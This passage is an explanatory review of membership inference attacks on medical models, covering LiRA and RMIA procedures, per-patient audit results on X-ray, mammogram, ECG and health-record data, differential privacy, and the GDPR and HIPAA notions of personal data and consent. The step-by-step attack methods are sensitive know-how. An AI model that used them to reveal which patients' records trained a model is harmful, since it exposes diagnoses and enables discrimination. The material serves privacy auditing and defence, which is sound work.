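# Membership inference as a privacy audit of medical machine learning: what it shows about patient consent, re-identification and legal duties

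## What a membership test measures and the legal terms it is compared with

Membership inference is the attempt to judge, from the behaviour of a trained machine learning model, whether a given record was in its training data. In medicine, the record might be a scan, a heart recording, a clinical note or a patient's whole hospital history. The model might be a small classifier that flags pneumonia, or a foundation model, which is a large model pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Developers and outside researchers use membership inference as a privacy audit, attacking a model to measure what it leaks about the people whose data went into it. Researchers, regulators and critics treat the results as evidence on whether patients are exposed, whether the model itself falls under privacy law, and whether someone used the records without permission.

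Suppose someone has a copy of one patient's chest X-ray and the radiologist's findings, and can send images to a diagnostic model. The model returns a probability for each of a dozen or so conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They submit the X-ray and check how closely the probabilities match the findings. A very close and very confident match is a hint that the developers trained the model on this image, but any decent model will also give a confident and correct answer for an easy image. Most of the technical work in the field goes into telling these two situations apart.

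### The membership game

Researchers make the problem precise by turning it into a game between a challenger, who trains models, and an attacker, who guesses. With the X-ray it runs like this:

1. The challenger trains two models by the same recipe, on training sets that are identical except that only one of them contains the patient's X-ray.
2. The challenger flips a coin to pick one of the two models.
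3. The attacker receives the X-ray, the correct findings and access to the chosen model, but does not learn how the coin fell.
4. The attacker guesses "in" or "out".
5. The two players repeat the game many times, with new coin flips, new training runs and other patients' images.

The repetition matters because a single correct guess proves nothing: a coin would get it right half the time.

Published versions of this game differ a little. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, train one model and use a coin flip to choose whether the attacker sees a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, start from nearly the same game and recast it as a statistical test between two families of models, those trained with the record and those trained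 without it. Testing one model on many records gives an average over patients. Training many models with and without the same record takes far more computation, but it lets an auditor draw conclusions about that record.

### Scoring the guesses

Most attacks give each record a score and label every record above some threshold a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members above it. Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The counts below are invented and describe one attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members at two thresholds.

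| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged (of 1,000) | 700 | 50 |
| Non-members flagged (of 1,000) | 400 | 1 |
| True-positive rate | 70% | 5% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 0.1% |
| Attacker advantage | 0.30 | 0.049 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 64% | 98% |

The loose threshold has a much higher advantage, but the strict result is much worse for the 50 patients it catches, because the attacker can be nearly sure they are members. The bottom row also depends on the share of candidates who are members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, about a third of the strict threshold's flags would be correct, compared with fewer than 2% of the loose threshold's.

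Attack AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't require choosing a threshold. An auditor plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold and measures the area under the curve. This area is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Joining the points for the two invented thresholds with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.66.

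Carlini and colleagues argue persuasively against using AUC or average accuracy to measure privacy. They compare a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else with one that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful. In a real test, a simple attack that flags the records on which a model makes the smallest errors reached 60% accuracy against an image classifier, but it was right only 48% of the time about the 1% of records it scored as most likely to be members. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and they built a stronger method, the likelihood-ratio attack, with that measure in mind.

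Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, audited chest X-ray classifiers built on existing image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. They trained 200 small diagnostic classifiers on the embeddings, each using a random half of 10,500 patients, so that every patient was in the training set of exactly 100 classifiers. The attack on a linear classifier using an encoder called BiomedCLIP had an AUC of 0.568 and a true-positive rate of about 0.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For a larger classifier using RAD-DINO, an encoder built for radiology, the figures were 0.907 and 12.4%. RAD-DINO's developers had pretrained it on images that included the audited dataset, so its figures are an upper bound for a specialist encoder.

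Those are aggregate results, which pool every record. The same 200 classifiers also give a separate figure for each image. For one X-ray the auditor has 100 scores from classifiers trained on it and 100 from classifiers trained without it. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the AUC for that image is

θ = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out) )

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each set of scores, and Φ converts a standard bell-curve value into a probability. If the means are equal, θ is 0.5 and the test does no better than chance at telling whether the image was in the training data. With means of 2 and 1 and variances of 1 (again invented numbers), θ is about 0.76.

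A patient usually has several images, so an auditor has to decide how to combine their scores. Askari and Golnari gave each patient the highest θ among that patient's images. By this measure, 59.6% of patients scored 0.9 or more under the larger RAD-DINO classifier, compared with 1.4% under a linear classifier on the same encoder. This rule gives patients with many images more chances at a high score, and Askari and Golnari found that it accounted for most of the apparent link between having many images and being easy to detect.

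Some tests do not test for membership at the patient level. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) reports an attack on a model that generates medical scans, but the attack tested only whether an individual slice had contributed to training. A negative result leaves open whether the developers used other slices from the same person.

### Why training leaves a trace

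*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought the method to machine learning, although genomics researchers had worked on a closely related problem since a 2008 attack on pooled DNA data. One of the models Shokri and colleagues attacked was trained on hospital records. They took 67,330 inpatient stays from public Texas discharge files, with fields for diagnoses, injuries, age, sex and length of stay, and used 10,000 of them to train the model on Google's commercial prediction service. The model predicted which of 100 common procedures a patient had undergone.

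The team could not see inside Google's model, so they trained ten imitations of it, which they called shadow models, on similar data. Because they knew which records had gone into each shadow model, they could train a classifier to recognise how a model's output on its training records differs from its output on new ones. They then applied this classifier to Google's model, using equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. For half of the procedures, more than 70% of the records it flagged were true members. For over 20 procedures, more than 85% were.

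The Texas model predicted the right procedure for 66% of its training records but only 51% of new ones. This gap indicates overfitting, which means that a model fits its training examples better than it fits the population they came from. Some gap is natural, because training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training examples and reduces its errors on other people's records less. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, and that in some settings the attacker's advantage is proportional to the gap.

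They also proved that membership inference can succeed without overfitting. A malicious developer can build a model that performs equally well on training data and new data but still reveals exactly which records it was trained on. A milder version of this problem can arise without malice. In the X-ray audit, the linear and the larger RAD-DINO classifiers diagnosed new patients about equally well, with diagnostic AUCs of 0.772 and 0.766, but the attack AUC was 0.694 for the linear classifier and 0.907 for the larger one. A hospital could not have detected this difference from diagnostic performance alone.

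Memorisation explains much of the leakage that overfitting does not. Large networks can store details of single examples, and Carlini and colleagues point to research suggesting that some of this storage may be necessary for the best performance on new data. Models memorise some patients more than others. If a thousand people in the training set have similar, unremarkable lungs, removing one of them barely changes the model, but removing the only image of a patient with a rare deformity and a metal implant may noticeably change how it responds to similar images. Askari and Golnari found more leakage for atypical patients and from classifiers with greater capacity or longer training. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, notes that small hospital cohorts often produce models that memorise heavily. Clinical notes add another risk because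 doctors copy text from one visit to the next, so a model trains on the same sentences repeatedly.

A training method is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, the probability that it produces any given kind of model from one dataset is at most e^ε (ε is epsilon) times the probability from the other. When ε is small, including a patient's record has little effect on which model the method is likely to produce. This limits how well any membership test can perform.

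### What an attacker learns, and what an attacker needs

Membership is one of several things a model or dataset might reveal. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, compares it with two older categories from database privacy research.

Identity disclosure, or re-identification, means linking data without a name to the person it describes. Someone who recognises a neighbour from the age, postcode and admission date on a nameless hospital record has re-identified that neighbour, even if the record contains nothing embarrassing.

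Attribute disclosure means learning a sensitive fact about a person. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 378,035 notes from small family practices. They then prompted it to write notes about particular patients, giving it each patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor's name and practice location. The generated notes separated patients who had had an abortion from those who had not with an AUC of 0.91, and the AUC for HIV was 0.82. To study the worst case, the researchers included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis in the training set.

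Membership disclosure means learning only that a person's data was in the training set. This can be trivial on its own. But if a model for predicting treatment response in HIV was trained only on HIV patients, learning that a man's record was in the training set reveals his diagnosis, even if the data had no column for disease. Domingo-Ferrer considers membership the weakest of the three disclosures except in cases like this one.

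An attacker can also use a membership test to infer a patient's attributes. If the attacker knows most of a patient's record, they can fill in the rest with "HIV positive" and then "HIV negative", and test which version is more likely to have been in the training data. Yeom and colleagues proved that an attacker who can infer attributes better for training records than for other people's records can also infer membership. Nobody had proved the converse when they wrote.

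A correct guess about a patient does not by itself show that a model leaked anything. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tuberculosis. A good model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. It should not flag it in a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient, who has tuberculosis, was in the training data. Ronaghi and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing patients in the training set with similar patients outside it, so that ordinary medical inference would show up in both groups.

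In the standard game, the attacker has the complete record, its correct label and, for the stronger attacks, enough similar data to train reference models (comparison models such as Shokri's shadow models). An attacker with a chest X-ray therefore already has the image and its findings, and learns only whether it was in the training set. Real attackers often have less. Ronaghi and colleagues tested attackers with increasing knowledge, from age, occupation and marital status to a list of medications and then fragments of the patient's latest note. With public demographics alone, their attack recovered sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. Appointment details, which a billing clerk or a relative might see, were enough to produce the figures for abortion and HIV. Tonekaboni and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of coded hospital records. Age and sex revealed almost nothing,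 while the first 50 codes of a patient's history raised the AUC for sensitive diagnoses to between 0.72 and 0.75, though part of that rise is ordinary medical inference.

What an attacker can learn also depends on their access to the model. With the least access, an outsider sees only the predicted diagnosis. Many services also return scores, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer, and Shokri and colleagues needed nothing more. Other developers release embeddings so that hospitals can build their own classifiers on top, and an attacker can probe those embeddings directly. If a developer releases the weights, the model's internal numbers, an attacker has everything the developer has except the training data. Researchers call this white-box access, as opposed to black-box access through queries. The attack on the scan generator used white-box access.

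### Personal data, anonymity and permission

Courts and regulators in Europe and the UK first ask whether something is personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, not what AUC an attack achieves. The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, split this definition into two questions: whether the information relates to a person and, if so, whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either is no, the data is anonymous and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to it. The EDPB treats identifiability as a matter of likelihood, considering the means an organisation is reasonably likely to use. The EU is also discussing the definition as it revises its digital laws. White's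 *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed, ahead of talks with the European Parliament, to keep the existing wording and add standards on pseudonymisation.

Several similar-sounding terms for data without names have different legal effects. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, and someone usually keeps the key. De-identified data, in the American sense, meets the standard in HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. One way to meet that standard is to remove 18 listed types of identifier, as *Building an Ethical and Trustworthy Biomedical AI Ecosystem* describes. Anonymous data, in the European sense, is data from which nobody can realistically be identified. The European test has no fixed list of fields to delete, so a hospital file can meet the American standard and still be personal data in Europe.

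Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends an independent research institute excerpts of patient records that do not identify anyone by themselves. The hospital may well be able to trace the patients, but whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute could do with them. The board's draft guidelines follow a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, *EDPS v SRB*. Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026), in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, summarise the ruling as holding that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for every recipient.

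Permission to use data is a separate matter from identifiability. Training a model on records that a hospital collected for treatment is secondary use, and consent is only one of the grounds that can justify it under the GDPR. According to an EDPB (2026) factsheet, the law presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose of collection, but the organisation still needs a valid legal basis, such as the public interest, and suitable safeguards. Health data has extra protection. In separate draft guidelines on research, the EDPB (2026) explains that EU or national law can authorise its use, and that where no such law applies, researchers can ask patients for explicit consent. That consent may be broad, covering an area of research before specific projects are planned, or dynamic, with further requests as projects develop. A hospital could thus lawfully train a model on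 a patient's X-ray without asking the patient, and a membership test would be just as positive as if the developers had no right to use the image.

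## The case that leakage shows patients are exposed

A diagnostic model can have an average attack AUC close to guessing even if an attacker could detect a few patients' participation almost every time. If 990 of 1,000 patients have an individual AUC of 0.505 and the other ten have 0.98, the average is about 0.51. A hospital whose audit gives that result will probably conclude that the model is safe to share, which some privacy researchers think is a mistake.

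Knolle, Menten and colleagues supplied most of the evidence for this view in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026). They attacked models built on seven medical datasets and measured the results for each patient. Knolle told Physics World, in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning" and that he had asked himself whether he would contribute his own data to a medical model.

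The argument also depends on membership being sensitive, and Knolle and colleagues accept that it may not be when the data comes from the general population. Their counterexample is a published model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. As with the HIV model described earlier, a successful membership test would reveal the patient's disease, which a blood test alone would not.

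Hellmich (2026), in the announcement from the Technical University of Munich, describes a hypothetical case from Knolle. A woman recovers from cancer and donates her data to research. Years later, she applies for private supplementary insurance. By then, an attacker has worked out that her data helped train a tumour model. The insurer gets this information through a data company and charges her a higher premium, and she never learns why. Georg Kaissis, one of the senior authors, says the attacker would need access to the model, the patient's data point (perhaps stolen in a cyberattack), and computers running models based on similar data. Critics reply that someone who already holds a patient's record would learn little more from the model.

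### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

Knolle and colleagues used the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced, known as LiRA. The problem it solves is that some records are easier than others. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of a standard image collection and looked at how each model handled the same few pictures. Models got some pictures right whether or not they had trained on them, and other pictures only after training on them. A single threshold for all records cannot separate these cases, so LiRA runs a separate test for each record. For one patient's X-ray, the attacker does the following:

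1. Collect data similar to the target model's training data, and train many reference models on random samples of it, half with the X-ray and half without.
2. Submit the X-ray to every reference model and note the probability p that each assigns to the correct finding.
3. Convert each probability to the logit scale, φ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while logits roughly follow a bell curve.
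4. Fit one bell curve (a Gaussian) to the values from models trained with the X-ray and another to the values from models trained without it. This takes only four numbers, two means and two variances.
5. Submit the X-ray to the target model and convert its probability in the same way. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, call the X-ray a member.

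Suppose, using invented numbers, that the models trained with the X-ray average 2.0 on the logit scale (a probability of 88%) and the models trained without it average 0.5 (62%), both with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the target model gives the correct finding a probability of 85%, its logit is 1.73, where the "with" curve is about 7.5 times as high as the "without" curve. If the target model gives 70%, the ratio falls to about 0.19, which is evidence that the X-ray was not used in training.

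The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, justifies using the likelihood ratio by proving that thresholding it catches the most true members for any given false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates this ideal, since it reduces the whole model to one confidence value and assumes that value follows bell curves. It still worked much better than earlier attacks. With 256 reference models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 8.4% of the members of an image classifier's training set, while flagging the records with the smallest errors identified none.

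Training reference models on each new target record takes a lot of computation, so Carlini and colleagues also built an offline version of the attack. The attacker trains all the reference models in advance, without the target record, and then checks how unlikely the target model's confidence would be if the record were not a member. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version's true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full attack's.

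Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, reduced the computation much further with an attack called RMIA, which can work with one or two reference models. It makes up for having so few models by comparing the X-ray with other records. The attacker divides the target model's probability for the X-ray by the average probability from the reference models, then does the same for several hundred other records. In its simplest form, the score is the share of those records with a lower ratio than the X-ray. For example, if the target model gives the X-ray 0.90 and the reference model gives it 0.60, the ratio is 1.5. If 470 of 500 other records have lower ratios, the score is 0.94. In a test with a single reference model, RMIA's AUC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's.

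Knolle and colleagues used RMIA to show that an outsider could attack models that are already public. They attacked two chest X-ray models from the open library TorchXRayVision. One was trained on CheXpert, an image collection from Stanford Hospital, and the other on MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Their only reference model was a third model from the library, trained on the PadChest collection, so they did not need to train any models or use a graphics processor. They tested 25,000 images from each hospital, and the attack AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

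In this test, members and non-members came from different hospitals. A model may be more confident about any image from the hospital that supplied its training data, even an image it was not trained on. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are not comparable with standard tests, but argue that a real attacker would face the same mixture of sources. That is a fair defence of the test's realism, but the result could still reflect recognition of the hospital rather than the patient.

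### Scoring each patient

The main audit avoids this problem. Like Askari and Golnari, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 target models for each dataset, each on a random half of the patients, so chance alone decided which models had seen a given patient. They also calculated each record's AUC with the same formula, which divides the difference between the two means by the square root of the summed variances and converts the result to a probability.

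The invented means of 2.0 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.6 give a fraction of 1.5 / √(0.36 + 0.36), or about 1.77, and an AUC of about 0.96. If someone randomly picked one model trained with the X-ray and one trained without it, the first would be more confident 96% of the time.

An AUC of 0.96 is still some way from certainty. With these two curves, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% would detect the X-ray in about 57% of the models trained on it, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, in about 28%.

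The method also tends to overstate the risk somewhat. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that models trained on random halves of one fixed dataset share much of their data. These models are more alike than models trained on fresh samples would be, so the variances in the formula are too small and the AUC is too high. When each model trains on half of the dataset, the simplest correction is to double the variances, which lowers the AUC in the worked example from 0.96 to about 0.89.

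Jälkö and colleagues confirmed in tests on census records and pathology images that uncorrected scores were too high. The simple correction sometimes lowered the scores too much on the census records, and one that needs more computation came closer to the reference value. Knolle and colleagues also trained on halves of their data, so their counts of highly vulnerable patients are probably too high. A patient would need an uncorrected score of about 0.99 to remain at 0.95 after the simple correction. But this correction doesn't change the ranking of patients, and Jälkö and colleagues still think the individual AUC captures worst-case risk well.

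Knolle and colleagues also give each patient the highest score among their records, because correctly identifying any one record reveals that the patient took part. If a woman's five mammograms score 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.96, her score is 0.96. Under this rule, some patients with many images get high scores by luck. With 100 models on each side, the estimate for a record that leaks nothing has a standard error of about 0.04. Someone with 18 such records, close to the average in the mammography dataset, would have a top score of about 0.57 if the errors were independent. Luck can inflate middling scores, but it doesn't explain scores above 0.95.

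Each patient's records also have to stay in the same random half. In early experiments, Knolle and colleagues split the data by record and underestimated the attack's strength against patients with several similar records. This is probably because a model trained without one of a patient's X-rays may have been trained on another that was almost identical.

### Near-chance averages and near-perfect individuals

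The seven datasets cover images, heart recordings and emergency-department records. The last column of the table shows how well the models did their intended job on unseen data, also measured as an AUC.

| Dataset | Data | What the model predicted | Performance (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays from 64,539 patients | 14 chest conditions | 0.892 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays from 65,379 patients | 14 chest conditions | 0.851 |
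| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images, number of patients unknown | Malignant, benign or not a growth | 0.872 |
| FairVision | 28,542 eye images, one per patient | Healthy or one of six disease categories | 0.817 |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms from 19,429 women | Breast density | 0.936 |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms from 18,869 patients | Five groups of heart findings | 0.916 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 records from 201,213 emergency patients | Admission to hospital | 0.815 |

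The models were small, with about 1.5 million parameters each, and performed within a few percentage points of published results. Knolle and colleagues took steps against overfitting, such as keeping only the version of each model that did best on new data. This answers the common objection that privacy audits attack carelessly trained models.

The attacks did little better than guessing on every dataset when measured across all records. Measuring each patient separately showed that every dataset contained a small group for whom the attack worked very well, with some scores close to 1.0, while most patients were barely affected. Daniel Rückert, another senior author, called the result "not a tolerable risk" in Hellmich.

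Aggregate measures missed these patients even at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, even though Carlini and colleagues had recommended low false-positive rates to correct misleading averages. Jälkö and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr in which the gap was just as wide. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected the most vulnerable record 99.9% of the time, compared with an average of 4% across records.

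A low aggregate AUC is weak evidence that nobody is exposed. Knolle and colleagues want audits to report attack success for each person, or for each record if the data has no patient identifiers. There is a separate dispute over how much legal weight to give a small vulnerable group.

Knolle and colleagues also tested attackers who had only part of a patient's record. The emergency-department model takes 64 features. They blanked out all but 20 that an outsider might plausibly obtain: age, sex, vital signs on arrival, and whether the patient complained of common problems such as chest pain or a cough. In another test, they kept only the ten features that best predict admission. For the heart recordings, they tried short snippets, and then only one of the twelve leads. The attacks generally became less successful, but some patients still had high scores even when the attacker had only the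 basic emergency-department information or the single lead. This partly answers critics who say the attack requires a record nobody else would have.

Most of the images were 64 × 64 pixels, far coarser than a radiologist would use. It is unclear whether this makes the results too high or too low, although the study's one direct comparison suggests they are too low.

### Larger models and smaller groups

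That comparison comes from a test of model size on the skin images, in which Knolle and colleagues trained four increasingly powerful models and counted the patients with a score of 0.95 or more. Vision transformers are networks that treat an image as a sequence of patches.

| Model | Share of patients at 0.95 or more |
|---|---|
| Small residual network | None |
| Larger residual network | 1 in 10,000 |
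| Vision transformer, 64 × 64 images | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer, 128 × 128 images | 1 in 10 |

The share rose a hundredfold between the last two rows, where the main change was image size. Diagnostic performance also improved greatly across the four models, so a hospital could avoid the risk only by giving up some of that performance. On CheXpert the risk again grew with model size, though from a lower level. The transformers diagnosed worse than the residual networks on that dataset, so a hospital using them would have taken on more risk without any diagnostic benefit.

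The skin image results call for some caution. In a dataset of about 16,500 images, 1 in 10,000 is one or two images. The dataset has no patient identifiers, so Knolle and colleagues counted every image as a different person. They also lacked the computing power to tune each model, so they reused the training settings they had tuned for the initial small one. Some of the increase may therefore come from larger models overfitting under settings that didn't suit them. This seems unlikely to explain all of the increase from zero to one in ten, and other researchers have also reported stronger attacks on larger models.

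Knolle and colleagues explain the trend with the theory that a model has to memorise some unusual cases to do well on new ones. If the theory is right, some trade-off between privacy and performance is unavoidable, especially for rare diseases.

The theory predicts that unusual patients are the most exposed. To see who the most exposed patients were, Knolle and colleagues took the 1% of records with the highest individual AUC in each dataset with enough demographic or clinical information, and compared the make-up of these records with that of the whole dataset. A group that supplied 10% of all records and 20% of the top 1% would be over-represented by 100%.

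In the emergency-department data, records from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, appeared 126% more often than expected among the most vulnerable records. Records from Black patients appeared 31% more often, and those from cancer patients 18% more often. In the mammography data, images rated BI-RADS-4, the radiologists' code for a finding that may be malignant, appeared 1,179% more often than expected, or nearly 13 times as often. Images of extremely dense breasts appeared 755% more often, and images of almost entirely fatty breasts 90% more often.

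The model behind the mammography results was trained only to predict breast density, without labels for suspicious findings. Images with such findings still left a stronger trace in the model, so a developer can't tell which patients are at risk by looking only at the training labels.

These percentages are relative. Every dataset has a top 1%, even if its highest scores are modest, so a figure of +126% shows who faces the largest risk but not how large that risk is. Knolle and colleagues also warn that breast density probably confounds the comparison between racial groups in the mammography data. Across all the comparisons, they found strong over-representation mostly in groups that made up less than 20% of a dataset, with a weak to moderate correlation between group size and risk. They conclude that group size explains the differences "at least in part".

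Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues, in *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, seem at first to contradict this. They studied medical foundation models fine-tuned (trained further) on private patient images. For each image they tested, they compared the error of a model trained with it to the error of an otherwise identical model trained without it. A large difference means the model memorised the image. They found memorisation in every combination of model and dataset, but the rarest diagnostic class was not the most memorised.

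To find out what else mattered, the researchers turned the images of chosen classes grey. This raised memorisation for one class and lowered it for another that was about equally rare. In a dataset with the same number of images in every class, where rarity could not explain the effect, turning images grey raised the memorisation score from 0.004 to 0.480. The researchers attribute that increase to visual distinctiveness. The opposite effects may have occurred because removing colour made one class stand out and took away what had made the other stand out.

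The two studies measure different things, and I see no direct conflict in their results.

Knolle and colleagues asked which patient groups appear most often among the most vulnerable 1% of records, mainly in classifiers trained for a single task. Parampottupadam and colleagues compared memorisation between diagnostic classes in fine-tuned foundation models. The results are compatible, because Knolle and colleagues found only a weak to moderate correlation between smaller group size and exposure, which leaves room for other causes. Small groups often have unusual images, and unusual images leave traces in the model. A hospital that checked only group sizes would therefore miss the risk to patients with a common diagnosis whose images look unusual.

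### What differential privacy changed

Knolle and colleagues also tested differential privacy as a defence, training models on the heart recordings and the mammograms at several values of epsilon. This training caps how far any one record can shift the model at each step, then adds random noise. If a method satisfies the definition given earlier, no membership test on a single record can exceed an AUC of e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 0.73 when epsilon is 1 and 0.95 when epsilon is 3. Knolle and colleagues used a slightly relaxed version of the definition and calculated their AUC limits from the noise itself.

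Patients' scores fell as the protection grew stronger, and in most runs they stayed below the ceiling. The exceptions were some patients' scores at the strongest setting, an epsilon of 1. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covered one record at a time, because many patients had contributed several. For someone with 18 mammograms, the combined guarantee can be as weak as 18 times epsilon. Knolle and colleagues conclude that protecting everyone requires a guarantee for each patient's whole contribution, which takes more noise or more data.

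They are optimistic that privacy need not make models much worse, citing other research in which models with strong guarantees lost little accuracy. Their own private models probably could have performed better, because the team tuned the training settings only once, at a very weak epsilon of 100. Parampottupadam and colleagues offer some support from fine-tuning with differential privacy and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. At an epsilon of 1, this cut leakage from the most memorised class by 90% and kept usable accuracy on focused diagnostic tasks. The protection came from the noise, not from training fewer parameters. Whether noise reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones is a separate question.

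Knolle and colleagues point out that federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, does not protect against membership inference, because the attack targets the finished model. According to Physics World, few hospitals or clinics have adopted differential privacy.

### Heart recordings and health-record models

Knolle and colleagues audited only models that classify or predict, and left generative models to future work. Many developers now instead release encoders for other teams to build on. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such encoders reveal whose heart recordings were used to train them.

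They trained four encoders on each of five public collections, using ten-second stretches of recording and no diagnoses. Two of the encoders were contrastive, which means they learned to give two altered copies of the same stretch similar embeddings. The other two learned to fill in hidden parts of a recording. The team then tried three kinds of attack on each person's data:

- With scores only, the attacker sees one number per stretch, such as how well the encoder fills in the hidden parts, and averages the 50 highest.
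- A learned attacker trains a small network on summaries of those scores.
- With embeddings, the attacker averages a person's embeddings and measures how close the result lies to those of five known members.

The table gives the range of attack AUCs across the four encoders.

| Collection | Scores only | Learned attacker | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB (wearable recordings) | 0.556–0.944 | 0.528–0.931 | 0.610–1.000 |
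| CHFDB (heart failure patients) | 0.580–0.760 | 0.560–0.800 | 0.550–1.000 |
| LTDB (long recordings) | 0.533–0.594 | 0.522–0.596 | 0.510–0.750 |
| MITDB (irregular heartbeats) | 0.563–0.647 | 0.585–0.594 | 0.540–0.680 |
| SHAREE (high blood pressure) | 0.490–0.637 | 0.588–0.667 | 0.520–0.690 |

Attacks on both contrastive encoders reached an AUC of 1.000 on BUTQDB and CHFDB when the attacker had embeddings. The encoders that fill in gaps often leaked more through their scores than through their embeddings. For one of them, the AUC on BUTQDB was 0.944 from scores alone and 0.750 from embeddings, so hiding the embeddings does not necessarily stop the leak. Training an attacker did not always improve the attack. For the same encoder, it lowered the AUC from 0.944 to 0.722.

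The main weakness of this audit is its choice of non-members. Each encoder had trained on nearly everyone in its own collection, so Wang and colleagues took non-members from the other collections. A high AUC may therefore mean that the attack recognised the recording device or the hospital rather than the person. The collections differ in ways a network could pick up. For example, BUTQDB was recorded at 1,000 samples per second and SHAREE at 128. The team converted everything to 250, but conversion can't restore fine detail that a slower recording never captured.

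Wang and colleagues say at one point that mixing sources removes dataset-specific cues, but their discussion concedes that such cues may contribute to the results. Mixing the non-members' sources does not solve this, because every member still comes from one collection and every non-member from somewhere else. The audit by Knolle and colleagues is much better evidence about individuals, because each model was trained on a random selection of patients from the same hospital.

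The groups also appear to have been very small. Many of the reported true-positive rates are fractions such as 0.333, 0.667 and 0.833, as happens when a test includes only a few members. Wang and colleagues set their thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1%, but a dozen people are too few to check whether they achieved it.

Wang and colleagues argue that identifying a recording's source is itself a privacy risk, because it may reveal which hospital treated someone or which study they joined. This is reasonable for a collection like CHFDB, where every patient had heart failure. But an attacker who could use a recording's technical quirks to match it to the collection might not need the model.

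*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reports much weaker leakage from a foundation model trained on health records. The researchers planted random canaries in the training data of a separate copy of the model and tried to detect them. The AUC rose from 0.512 to 0.549 during training, and the test could identify few examples confidently. They also had the model continue patients' histories. Given 320 to 400 earlier entries, it did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on patients from its training data than on others.

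Those are averages, which Knolle and colleagues would distrust, but the researchers also measured the proportion of canaries that the model had strongly memorised. It rose from 0.009 to 0.036, so this group was small but growing. Random canaries may also be easier or harder to detect than real patients with unusual histories. An audit of the second kind, which trains many models with and without each real patient, would take a great deal of computation for a model of this size.

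## The case that the risk is overstated

The two obvious ways for a hospital to respond to the results of Knolle and colleagues are to train its models with differential privacy or to stop sharing them. Both can leave patients worse off, which a group of privacy researchers at the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Catalonia thinks is usually unnecessary. Domingo-Ferrer, a member of the group, objects to an assumption he finds in European regulation, that releasing a trained model endangers people about as much as releasing its training data. Someone who obtains a model, unlike someone who obtains the hospital's files, can't simply read the patients' data. They have to attack the model, and the attack may give the wrong answer.

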